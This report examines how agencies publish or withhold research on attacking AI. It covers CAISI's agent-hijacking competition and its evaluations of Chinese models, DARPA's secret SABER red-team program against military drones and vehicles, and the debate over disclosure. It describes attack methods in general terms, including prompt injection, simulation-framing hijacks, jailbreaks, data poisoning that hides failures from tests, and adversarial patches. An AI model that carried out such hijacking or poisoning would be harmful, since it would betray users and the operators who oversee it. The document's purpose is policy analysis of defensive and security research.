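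The researchers divided the results among three groups.

| Recipient | What they received |
|---|---|
| The public | The paper, the test software without the attacks, and 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's model Qwen |
| Partner companies | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | All the competition data |

Open-weight models have parameters that anyone can download. Outside researchers can also ask Gray Swan to test a model against a private set of 2,679 attacks.

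Dziemian and colleagues shared the private data to support research on making models more robust. They also found families of attacks that worked on many models with only small changes. The largest family, which told the agent it was in a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They described these families only in general terms "to prevent misuse". The US AI Safety Institute had not given that reason for withholding its attacks in 2025. But Dziemian and colleagues printed short examples of three other strategies and named 27 strategies in all.

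Using Qwen for the public examples makes technical sense because attacks on strong models are usually more dangerous to publish. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of the sampled attacks that beat Qwen worked on Opus. The 95 published attacks had failed on every closed model in the test.

That protected the customers of American companies better than it protected people who use Qwen. The researchers did not name Alibaba, which develops Qwen, among the companies that helped with the competition, and they did not rule out that the attacks would also work on other open-weight models. Developers can train the next version of an open-weight model to resist such attacks, but they can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

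CAISI's influence on these decisions is unclear. Gray Swan ran the competition and wrote the paper, while CAISI and the UK institute commented on the scoring, the scenarios and the text. Gray Swan and the companies probably made most of the decisions about the release, so it is weaker evidence of government policy than the 2025 study. But CAISI promoted the paper in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, where it said comparing models publicly could help people choose which ones to use in agents. It planned to use the private data to improve its own tests.

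Dziemian and colleagues had promised regular new rounds because fixed sets of attacks go out of date quickly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the AI company Reflection, lists five more rounds between early 2026 and August. The report also lists the center, under its third name, as a partner.

### Evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI tests Chinese models partly because the AI Action Plan instructs it to study the leading ones and publish its evaluations. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which NIST published in September 2025, cites this instruction and compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents running on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered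 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The evaluation had both a security and a commercial purpose. Lutnick said in the announcement that it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A ranking can persuade businesses to avoid a model even if they don't learn how to attack it. CAISI used public prompts for the jailbreak result, so it did not need a new attack, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

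Public attacks were much less informative by the following summer. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested another Chinese model against 31 public attacks, planting each in emails, calendar entries and documents. It selected the best attack for each situation in a trial run, then measured the results on separate scenarios. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. It would have scored perfectly on a test limited to attacks already in circulation, which is a strong argument for letting testers devise new ones.

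CAISI published these scores and explained how it obtained them, but kept both the automated system and HijackEval, its set of hijacking scenarios, private. The system would be valuable to an attacker because it does the work that human red teams did in 2025. CAISI did not give danger as the reason, though, and its other choices suggest that it also wanted to keep its tests fair. It keeps PortBench private, which only tests whether a model can rewrite programs in another language, but has published CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges.

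A model's score on a public test is hard to trust because the model may have seen the test during training. CAISI described PortBench as uncontaminated, meaning that models had not seen it in training. In its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, NIST reported that the model did worse than the developer's own report would suggest on some tests missing from that report, including PortBench.

CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and probably better than other open-weight models at resisting hijacking. These results also make it harder to dismiss the evaluations as advertising for American companies.

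### What changed with the center's name

The first renaming came with a change of mission. MeriTalk reported that the Trump administration wanted NIST to move from evaluating existential risks to developing security practices and ways of measuring AI. Research on agent hijacking fits both missions, which may be why it continued with so little interruption. In May 2026, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of a related group, its AI Safety Consortium, and gave it new goals that include innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026).

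The second renaming changed less. The tasks on NIST's current page for CAISSI, which include looking for backdoors in foreign models, closely match those the U.S. Department of Commerce announced for CAISI in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI still issues draft guidance for public comment, and one draft is open until February 2027.

The center was already publishing success rates and withholding its best attacks before both changes, when it was the US AI Safety Institute. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) shows that it had also planned to report weaknesses to developers.

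After June 2025, the center began to publish regular comparisons of Chinese and American models, which the AI Action Plan required. It also relied more on private tests. In January 2025 it had released the scenarios it used to test for hijacking and withheld only the new attacks, but in July 2026 it withheld HijackEval's scenarios as well. The center's new name probably had little to do with this. Models had become better at resisting public attacks, and a center that publishes rankings has more reason to worry that developers will prepare for the test.

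The center's agreements with companies may matter more than its name. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that more developers signed agreements in May 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to match CAISI's directives. The center depends on these companies for early access to their models, which it can't force them to provide. But it can download a Chinese open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers without the developer's cooperation. It therefore risks less by publishing an unflattering result about GLM-5.2 than about an unreleased American model, even if its testers apply the same standards to both.

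## SABER: DARPA's secret program to attack battlefield AI

NIST's testing center withholds its best attacks on AI agents but publishes how often they work. Researchers in DARPA's SABER program need permission to publish even those success rates. DARPA's Information Innovation Office runs SABER and also ran GARD, which dealt with many of the same weaknesses. But DARPA pays SABER's contractors to attack military systems, which GARD's researchers had to avoid.

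DARPA announced the program on January 29 in a notice, *Future Program* (2025), and asked for proposals on March 12 in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). The program aims to build a red team that can attack self-driving military vehicles and drones in realistic conditions, and to develop a method that other Pentagon testers can copy. Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, managed the program when it began.

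### The gap between the laboratory and the battlefield

DARPA says it created SABER because nobody knows how well published attacks would work in a war. It explained in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they had complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings, neither of which an enemy would usually have.

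The first difficulty is getting access to the model. Many published attacks assume the attacker already has the model's parameters, and the researchers don't have to explain how the attacker got them. A real attacker would have to steal them from a drone or a server, or attack without them.

The second is control over the model's input. On a battlefield, the target and the camera may both be moving, the light and weather change, and the sensor processes the picture before the model receives it. In MITRE's APRICOT tests, just printing and photographing the patches cut their success by more than half.

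DARPA therefore treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on what an attack can do, and considers it an open question whether attacks come close to it in practice. This suggests that the published research exaggerates the danger, but Bastian also gave a reason it might understate it. He told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that researchers had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings. An enemy who combined several of these attacks might do damage that a study of the model alone would miss.

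The Pentagon also had no established way to find out whether its battlefield AI could withstand an attack. Bastian (2025) told prospective bidders that its cybersecurity testers finish with a mock attack on the complete system, but that the equivalent process for AI stopped at looking for weaknesses in isolation. The military had no testing ground for AI red teams and no proper guidelines for certifying them. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that companies were doing plenty of red teaming, but on generative AI rather than the older kinds of machine learning that guide vehicles. The Army wants such vehicles to carry supplies and evacuate casualties, and he said it needed to trust them before deploying them on a large scale.

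### How the red team attacks

SABER's attackers can use four kinds of attack, which DARPA abbreviates as PACE: physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare. A physical attack changes the scene, for instance by adding a printed patch. Adversarial AI means computing an input that the model will get wrong. A cyber attack breaks into a computer or database, and electronic warfare uses radio waves, light or other electromagnetic energy to interfere with a sensor.

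Any attack developed under SABER has to work through the AI. The program covers breaking into a vehicle and changing the model's parameters so that the vehicle steers badly, but not taking over the steering directly, because that would be an ordinary cyberattack.

DARPA calls a sequence of such steps an "AI kill chain", and several of its examples can be combined into one. The red team might first break into a system and copy the model's parameters, which turns a black-box problem into a white-box one. It could then compute a patch against that exact model, print it on glare-resistant material and place it where the vehicle will pass. In another of DARPA's examples, the attacker gets into the store of data used to retrain a model and poisons the data. The retrained model then fails in one environment but still performs well on test ranges, so an ordinary test would not reveal the damage.

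Bastian's slides mark eight places where an attacker could interfere with a drone's AI, from the scenery that ends up in the training data, through the sensors and databases, to the finished model in flight.

SABER's contractors develop the attack tools, and one of them combines them all into a single kit. A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and university research centers, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. Other DARPA and government researchers provide the vehicles and drones and act as the blue team, the side under attack.

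The red team starts without passwords, preinstalled backdoors or model parameters. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA told bidders that it would compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which apparently gives the attacker even less access than black-box. It also plans to experiment with how stealthy the attacks are.

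### The two exercises

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. It starts using the contractors' new tools in month three.

The first exercise is against an autonomous ground vehicle that has to cross rough terrain to reach a goal. Besides cameras, it will probably have thermal imaging, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The red team tries to lower the vehicle's average speed by interfering with its perception. If an attack makes the software label a passable track as an obstacle, the route planner will slow the vehicle down or choose a longer route, even though the planner itself is working correctly. DARPA told the red team to consider effects on several sensors, so it can't rely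 on fooling just one.

In the second exercise, the targets are small helicopter-type drones, probably with only ordinary and thermal cameras. Their AI is meant to let them finish a reconnaissance or strike mission after an enemy jams the link to the operator. The red team tries to make those missions fail. It is harder to know where to put a patch against a drone than against a ground vehicle, because a drone can approach from any direction while a ground vehicle follows fairly predictable paths.

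DARPA chose models that interpret sensor data because it expected these models to be widespread in military systems sooner than generative AI, which it left out. According to DARPA's program page, the targets are systems the military could deploy within one to three years.

### Scoring an attack

GARD's scores measured how much of a model's lost accuracy a defense recovered. SABER's score, AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE), measures the attack:

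ARTE = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the target's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a vehicle that usually averages 20 kilometers an hour slows to 10, P is 0.5. T is the time needed to create and deliver the attack, and C is its cost, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The three weights, written θ, reflect how much each factor matters in the exercise and add up to 1. A better attack has lower P, T and C, and therefore a higher score. The lowest possible score is 1, for an attack that does no damage and takes the maximum time and money.

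Suppose all three weights are one third, T is 0.4 and C is 0.3. With P at 0.5, the sum in the brackets is 0.4 and ARTE is 2.5. If better tools cut P to 0.2, the sum falls to 0.3 and ARTE rises to about 3.3, a gain of 33%. The table shows how far P would have to fall to reach each of DARPA's targets if time and cost stayed the same.

| Experiment | Target gain over baseline | ARTE needed | P needed |
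|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Baseline | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| Month 3 | 10% | 2.75 | 0.39 |
| Month 6 | 20% | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| Month 9 | 40% | 3.5 | 0.16 |

An attack with P at 0.2 would therefore meet the month-six target but miss the one for month nine.

The red team can also raise its score without doing more damage. If P stayed at 0.5 but T and C fell from a combined 0.7 to 0.5, ARTE would reach 3.0 and meet the month-six target. Counting T and C makes sense for a military test, because an enemy is more likely to use an attack that soldiers can set up in minutes than one that takes a laboratory a month. But a rising score doesn't necessarily mean that a vehicle is easier to stop.

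Bastian's slides describe the reciprocal, 1/ARTE, as a stand-in for operational security risk. The reciprocal is the weighted sum in the brackets, so it gets smaller as attacks get more damaging, quicker or cheaper. A lower number is therefore worse for the people who use the vehicle.

Scores from the two exercises won't be directly comparable, because DARPA may change the weights and will decide after each baseline test how to scale time and cost.

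### The secrecy terms

DARPA expected SABER's work to span the unclassified, controlled unclassified information (CUI) and SECRET levels. It called SABER a "Secret collateral program", which means the information is classified but does not have the extra access controls of the most sensitive programs. Techniques classified above SECRET are out of scope.

The guide that specifies which parts of SABER are classified is controlled unclassified information (CUI), so the public can't read it. DARPA offered it only to eligible organizations that asked by March 31, 2025 and included an assessment of their cybersecurity. Each lead contractor must be an American organization able to handle SECRET material, with at least three US citizens in key management posts who already hold SECRET clearances. Everyone who takes part in the exercises also needs a clearance.

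The call excludes foreign organizations and individuals, whereas GARD had contributors in Ireland. In the FAQ, DARPA allowed US permanent residents to do some work, but not on the CUI or classified parts. A university with foreign students on its team would need a plan to keep them away from classified work.

Contractors also need DARPA's permission before publishing "any information or results" related to the program. One bidder asked whether university subcontractors could do fundamental research without publication limits. DARPA replied that SABER was "a non-fundamental research program" and that the agency would have to review and approve any publication.

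DARPA justified this with nearly the same standard it had set for GARD, although the two programs had different targets. It expected either that fundamental research could not meet SABER's goals, or that the work was highly likely to disclose how military systems perform or how manufacturers make critical defense technology.

There is good reason to restrict much of what SABER will produce, because an enemy who read a report on which adversarial patch stops which vehicle would know what to print and where to put it. The executive order on classification covers such information.

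This reason applies less well to SABER's general methods. DARPA told bidders it wanted attacks that could be "generic", meaning usable against a variety of systems, and Bastian expected the red team's procedures to carry over to new battlefield systems. A better way to print patches, or to compute ones that still work in rain and glare, need not reveal anything about a particular vehicle. Researchers regularly publish such work, as Xu and colleagues did after using GARD's materials. DARPA could approve these papers one at a time, but SABER researchers have to ask first, whereas GARD research was normally published.

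That could leave some defenders uninformed. Self-driving trucks and delivery robots also rely on cameras and lidar, so an attack that slows an Army vehicle might work on them. Draper wanted knowledge from GARD to reach civilian developers. Under SABER's terms, those developers would learn about such an attack only if DARPA approved its release or someone else discovered it.

Even SABER is only partly secret. When a bidder asked how much research could be done in unclassified settings before the exercises, DARPA answered "likely a good amount". Much of the sensitive information probably emerges when a tool is used on a real vehicle.

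### Attack without defense

A bidder asked whether SABER covered only attacks or also evaluating vulnerabilities and defending against them. DARPA answered that it wanted to assess vulnerabilities but "is not interested in defense". In reply to another question, it said that making the blue team's systems more robust was outside the program, but that the red team would certainly share feedback.

DARPA may have wanted to keep a small program focused. A red team that also had to fix the weaknesses it found would have less time to look for them, and the developers know their own vehicles best. Outside observers have still tended to describe the work as defensive. Military & Aerospace Electronics headlined its report on one contract *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). That description fits the program's purpose, since the Pentagon can't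 fix weaknesses it doesn't know about, but the contractors' job is to develop attacks.

Those attacks could also be used against other countries. Another bidder asked whether proposals could include ways of attacking "adversarial AI Enabled UAS", apparently meaning an enemy's AI-enabled drones. DARPA said this was "certainly within scope" but didn't explain its answer. The exercises involve only American systems.

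The organizations that DARPA hopes will use SABER's results could use them for defense or attack. They include the Pentagon's operational test office and an Army office that supplies simulated threats for training and tests. They also include US Cyber Command, which both protects military networks and carries out offensive operations. SIGNAL Media also lists the NSA as a partner. This doesn't prove that DARPA built SABER to produce weapons, because Cyber Command and the NSA also have systems to protect.

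If the military does want to use these techniques, it has another reason to keep them secret, because an enemy who read about an attack could test it on their own drones and retrain them to resist it. IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret for a similar reason. DARPA has not given that reason for SABER's secrecy, and it is an inference from one short answer and a list of partners.

### What DARPA left public

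Although SABER is described as secret, DARPA has published its goals, its scoring formula and targets, its 24-month schedule, and the kinds of attack and weak point that interest the agency. The call for proposals told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point, New York. DARPA also promoted the program in a video, which Tech Briefs' *Meet SABER* transcribes, and approved Bastian's slides for unlimited distribution.

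DARPA had to publish some of this because it wanted bids from specialists in printing, robotics, hacking and electronic warfare. Many of them had probably never worked with it before, and they needed to know roughly what the job was. The public material also helps an enemy very little. The list of eight places to attack a drone doesn't explain how to attack any of them, and most of the categories were already in NIST's taxonomy.

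DARPA did not name the vehicles and drones. One bidder assumed in a question that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, a DARPA program on off-road driving, and DARPA answered without correcting the assumption. RACER would be a natural choice. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reports that the program had finished its final tests by January 2026 and was ready to hand over its software to military units and commercial users. If RACER is the target, SABER's red team may find weaknesses in software that private companies are about to use, and those companies would have a strong interest in the results.

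Bastian told bidders that no adequate tools existed for red teaming military AI in the field. The slide that makes this point links to the public documentation of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, GARD's most widely used product. He evidently regarded the toolbox as a starting point that fell well short of what a battlefield attacker would need. This should somewhat reassure anyone worried that GARD armed America's enemies, although Bastian was also arguing for a new program and had reason to stress what was missing.

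### Contracts and results so far

DARPA planned to start SABER in early November 2025, but the first known contracts date from February 1, 2026. BAE Systems received one worth $3,888,370, according to the award notice copied by SAM Daily (2026), and Lockheed Martin received one worth $4,699,075, according to BidPulsar (2026). In the BAE notice, DARPA said the research was too uncertain for a fixed price and the technology was beyond the current state of the art. HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026) records 51 bids and an end date of January 31, 2028.

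Kitware (2026) announced a third contract on May 4, for $4 million over two years. The company, which builds much of its software on open-source code, is developing physical attacks and will take part in the field tests with Scientific Systems Company, a specialist in autonomous vehicles. The three known contracts total about $12.6 million. There may be others, and the notices do not show who is building the combined toolkit.

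If DARPA counts its 24 months from February 2026, the first exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027. The baseline experiment would have taken place in June, with further ones in August and November, and the drone exercise would begin in March 2027. Kitware's later start may have moved these dates. DARPA has not confirmed them and does not appear to have published any results.

The baseline result would be especially informative about GARD because the government team attacks a modern military vehicle using only existing techniques, which could include those in IBM's toolbox. The worry that rivals could use published attacks against American forces would become much more serious if these techniques stopped the vehicle, and less serious if they barely slowed it. DARPA could release the overall ARTE score without revealing much, since a damaging attack and one that takes few resources can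 receive the same score, but it has not publicly committed to doing so.

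## Whether publishing attacks helps attackers or defenders more

Without results from SABER, judging whether GARD's software or NIST's taxonomy did more harm than good requires other evidence. Some of that evidence concerns attacks on machine learning models. The rest comes from ordinary hacking or other misuses of AI and applies only by analogy.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then researchers at Oxford, proposed a way to think about the problem in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019). In their framework, the effect of publishing research depends mainly on:

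- what attackers could find out without it
- how well attackers and defenders can each use it
- whether a fix exists and reaches the people who need it.

Publishing an attack is most useful to people who can run and modify a program but couldn't have invented the method. Suppose a laboratory releases software that designs a printed pattern to hide cars from camera systems. A foreign army's research institute would gain little from a copy because it could probably write the same program. Someone who has never programmed would also gain little because they couldn't adapt the software to a target. Releasing polished code increases the number of people who benefit because code takes less skill to use than a paper does.

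A carmaker benefits only if its engineers hear about the pattern, can make their detector resist it, and can get the new version into cars already on the road.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but they warn against assuming the same of AI research. They say AI researchers borrowed their ideas about disclosure from computer security, where conditions differ.

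### Why a published weakness may stay open

When someone reports a bug in ordinary software, the vendor can usually fix a small piece of code and send everyone the same update. Shevlane and Dafoe worry that some uses of AI exploit people and institutions, which nobody can update this way. For example, voice-cloning software makes it unsafe for a bank to confirm transfers by phone, so the bank has to change its procedures and retrain its staff. This argument is about people misusing AI that works properly, so it applies to attacks on models only by analogy.

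*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes a similar argument about the models themselves. It describes several differences between the two kinds of weakness.

| | Ordinary software flaw | Machine learning weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cause | A programming mistake | What the model learned from its data |
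| Usual remedy | A small change to the code | Retraining or partial protection, often at a cost in money or accuracy |
| Who can use the same fix | Usually everyone with that version | Sometimes only one user, if the model adapts to each person |
| Demonstration attacks | Work in at least some favorable conditions | Often fail outside the laboratory |

In a competition to make image classifiers resist subtle noise, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and its developers had to train it on more than a billion extra images. Attackers could still fool it more than half the time. A defense that stops attackers from hiding a tank from a classifier may also make it easier for them to make it detect a tank where there is none.

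Language models are no easier to fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, says developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into something like a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the user's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and other text.

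Partial fixes also have to reach users. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) reports that companies differ greatly in whether they acknowledge weaknesses specific to AI, and cites a case in which even major providers were slow to respond to a report about language-processing systems.

Ordinary software may also be losing some of its advantage over machine learning. An article described in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for faster, better coordinated patching because AI in both the United States and China can now discover software flaws. The article doesn't provide evidence about attacks on models.

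### Protecting a model that nobody can fully patch

One reply is that defenders can manage the risk without fixing the model. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that organizations can do this through the design of the larger system. NIST's taxonomy similarly suggests limiting what an AI assistant can access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the Air Force, calls strong cybersecurity the first line of defense against many, and probably most, attacks on AI.

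Cybersecurity works well against an attacker who has to steal a model or corrupt a database, but it doesn't stop an attack that comes in through the model's camera, such as a sticker on a road sign.

Lohn and Hoffman went further and treated the lack of patches as a reason to disclose more. Existing policies often keep a flaw secret if nobody can fix it. The British government, for example, does not disclose flaws in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one flaw in such software brings no security benefit. If governments applied this rule to machine learning, people would keep using many vulnerable systems without knowing the risk. Users who know the risk can reduce it, for example by turning off face recognition on a phone or adding a second sensor.

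Lohn and Hoffman also wanted researchers to release more working demonstrations of attacks. A security team can often tell whether ordinary software has a known flaw by checking its version number, but it may have to attack its own copy of a model to find out whether the model is vulnerable. They thought releasing these demonstrations was less risky than releasing exploits for ordinary software because attacks on machine learning so often fail in practice.

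The main disagreement about patching is whether to disclose weaknesses that have no fix. Secrecy protects people only until an attacker finds the weakness, while disclosure helps them only if they can reduce the risk without a fix. A company that uses an AI assistant usually can, but a driver whose car misreads altered signs mostly has to trust the carmaker.

### RAND's field tests and later work

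Lohn and Hoffman's argument for releasing demonstrations depends on the attacks being unreliable. Later in 2022, RAND, a research organization that does a lot of work for the Pentagon, tested whether they are. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined American forces searching from the air for a valuable target while the enemy tried to hide it from the Americans' AI. Lohn also worked on the RAND study, so the two works are not fully independent.

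The team designed patches against three object detectors, with full knowledge of each model. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. They then printed the patches, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patches interfered with detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. The team estimated that an enemy might need patches at least the size of football fields to hide something from realistic distances.

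Video makes hiding even harder. Suppose a patch hides a vehicle from the detector in 99% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector will spot the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds on average. If the frames are independent, the chance of staying hidden for ten seconds is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But neighboring frames look alike, so a patch that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, and a real vehicle might stay hidden for longer stretches than this suggests.

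Zhang and colleagues also found that crude methods could work better than sophisticated ones. A speaker recognition system identified the right person 82% of the time. A published attack that adds carefully computed noise cut this to 70%, while slightly lowering the recording's sampling rate cut it to 32%. Attackers who can get that result with basic audio editing have little need for published research.

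The study is limited because it tested concealment but not decoys, and because two of its three object detectors were not designed for the desert where the team filmed. Some later work still supports its general conclusion. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) warns that academic attacks may fail in real conditions, and says that hacking the AI part of a system is often more practical for someone who already has access to it. DARPA had raised the same doubt about academic attacks when it announced SABER.

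*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes a newer experiment with a printed patch, about 1.2 by 0.8 meters, on a car's roof. The patch cut the detector's confidence that a vehicle was present to about 20–34% of its normal level. Woo and Lee had fine-tuned the detector on a set of aerial car images that RAND also used. A patch that size is easy to carry, which weakens RAND's conclusion that patches can't hide a moving vehicle.

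But Woo and Lee also had full knowledge of the model, and a lower confidence score doesn't always mean the model missed the car. Strips placed around the car worked best in digital tests, while the roof patch worked best outdoors, so attackers still can't rely on digital results to predict what will work in the field.

### The case for restriction

Reliable fixes are scarce, so people who want to restrict attack research can argue that publication gives attackers a lasting benefit but gives defenders only a warning and some partial protection.

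Another RAND experiment shows how much damage an attacker can do with a public method. Zhang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, published in 2014, against a small image classifier that was normally 73% accurate. With full knowledge of the model, they cut its accuracy to 8%. With no access to the model, its design or its training data, they trained a substitute on their own data and used it to cut the original model's accuracy to 18%. Keeping the model secret therefore preserved only 10 percentage points of accuracy. The team warned that results on such a simple model might not carry over to others.

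A slow military response would make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a force would take days or weeks to develop a countermeasure and weeks to train people, although it could send out a software update within hours. The time needed to notice the attack would vary widely and depend partly on luck. A fooled detector may show nothing, so a published attack could do a lot of damage before anyone responded.

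But their findings also weaken this argument. They wrote that once a force has identified an attack, updating the model to resist that particular example is often trivial. In a simulation, small metal reflectors cut a radar-image detector's score from 57% to 32%, and retraining brought it back to 56%. The enemy could then try a different attack. They compared this with the contest over radar in the Second World War, when the side that reacted faster had the advantage. Forces that can update models quickly have less to fear from publication, and a library of known attacks lets them train against many attacks in advance.

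The case that publishing helps attackers also depends on rivals having the skill to use what they read. Defense One's *To China’s war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes how the Chinese military is preparing for "counter-AI" warfare, which aims to deceive or disrupt an opponent's AI. In May 2025 the military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, proposed attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power together. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists poisoned data, backdoors and adversarial attacks as counter-AI methods. Chinese companies sell inflatable decoys with moving parts, and camouflage that disguises vehicles from cameras, radar and heat sensors.

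These methods overlap heavily with NIST's taxonomy, but that doesn't show where Chinese planners learned them. Neither Defense One nor any other known source reports a Chinese military writer citing an American publication. Some of the deception is much older than machine learning. In one exercise, the defending side used decoy guns and imitation signals to fool the attackers' AI-assisted targeting, so the attackers' artillery fired at nothing and revealed its position.

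Chinese researchers can also devise their own attacks. In March 2019, before GARD's research began, Tencent's security laboratory announced several ways to fool the AI in a Tesla, including one that used a pattern hidden on a TV screen, according to MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019). *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu et al., 2026), by researchers mostly at a Chinese university, describes clothing designed to hide people from drones' detection software and mentions its military value.

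This evidence supports both sides. It shows that China has people who could use American research, so publication might save them time, but also that they could discover much of it without American help. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, that reduces the harm from publishing. The knowledge can also help China defend its systems. The Star's *Google AI expert warns of ‘data poisoning’* (2023) reports that Google researcher Nicholas Carlini explained the threat at a conference in Shanghai while a Chinese team was working on a defense.

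That defensive use matters because the United States may want to attack Chinese AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (February 2026) urges Washington to invest in ways to deceive China's increasingly capable surveillance systems. As with SABER's attacks, publishing such a method could help the other side train its models to resist it. This is the strongest reason to restrict a general method even when it reveals nothing about an American weapon, but it applies only to methods the military might use.

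### An attacker whose AI agents read the research

AI agents may let more people use published research. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes a June 2026 case in which an attacker set up several AI agents to refine malware so that security products wouldn't detect it. The agents searched security research for new techniques, matched them to known cybersecurity frameworks, tried them in a test environment and reported the results.

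This was conventional hacking, not an attempt to fool a machine learning model, and GAO based its account on industry reporting. But the same process could work with papers on evasion or prompt injection. Attackers would no longer need to understand every paper if they had agents that could find one and test the attack it describes. A well-organized catalogue such as ATLAS would make the agents' search easier.

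GAO also describes a February 2026 case in which a hacker with little skill used commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The hacker used stolen passwords to get into poorly secured devices. AI evidently helped, but the attack relied on victims neglecting basic precautions and would have worked without any new research.

The most direct evidence about machine learning suggests the opposite, though it is older. The AI agents that Carlini and colleagues tested in 2025 did not do significantly better when given a paper on how to break a defense. Newer agents may be able to use such a paper more effectively.

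Defenders can automate the same work. If researchers publish new attacks, a company could have agents read them each week and try them on its own products.

### The case for release

The best evidence for openness is that defenses have often failed once skilled people attacked them. In 2017 Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting altered images. The next year they and Anish Athalye examined nine defenses that a leading machine learning conference had accepted. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, and the team defeated six of those completely and one partly. In 2020 another team that included Carlini got past the 13 defenses mentioned earlier.

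The problem has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks beat most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The paper cites similar failures among defenses against backdoors, poisoning and attacks on the privacy of training data.

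All of this evidence is about machine learning itself. Inventors repeatedly tested their defenses and believed they worked, and other people showed that they didn't. Without those people, companies might have relied on the defenses in products, and their customers would have discovered the failures through a real attack.

Someone who favors restriction could argue that defenses can be tested privately. NIST's testing center already keeps its best attacks on AI agents private, and a small group of vetted researchers could check each new defense before anyone relied on it. That might work for a few important products, but it would be much harder for the whole field, because so many researchers propose defenses and the vetted group could make the same mistakes as the inventors. Outsiders would also have to trust the group when it said a defense had passed.

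Another argument for release is that most of the knowledge is already public, as NIST's count of published papers shows. This is a strong reason not to try to hide well-known methods. But publishing new attacks could still do harm, and it could still make a difference when an agency gathers scattered methods into one tested library.

Supporters of release also say that far more defenders than attackers lack expertise, so defenders have more to gain from free tools and explanations. Some evidence suggests that defenders do lack expertise. Most of the businesses in Microsoft's 2020 survey lacked the right tools to protect their machine learning systems. GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in January 2022 that techniques for defending trained models were "brand new". GAO lists a shortage of AI skills among the obstacles facing cybersecurity teams in 2026, but it studied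 teams that use AI to protect ordinary computer systems, so this evidence applies only by analogy.

No known survey measures attackers' skills, so the comparison is a guess. It is plausible because every organization that uses a model has something to defend, while only some people want to attack one.

A small business with no security staff won't install Armory, but it benefits if the company that sold it the model, or an outside tester, uses such tools. An unskilled criminal can benefit more directly, by running the code. The case for releasing code therefore depends on whether sellers and testers actually use it or it mainly reaches people who want a ready-made attack.

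### What a restriction would cover

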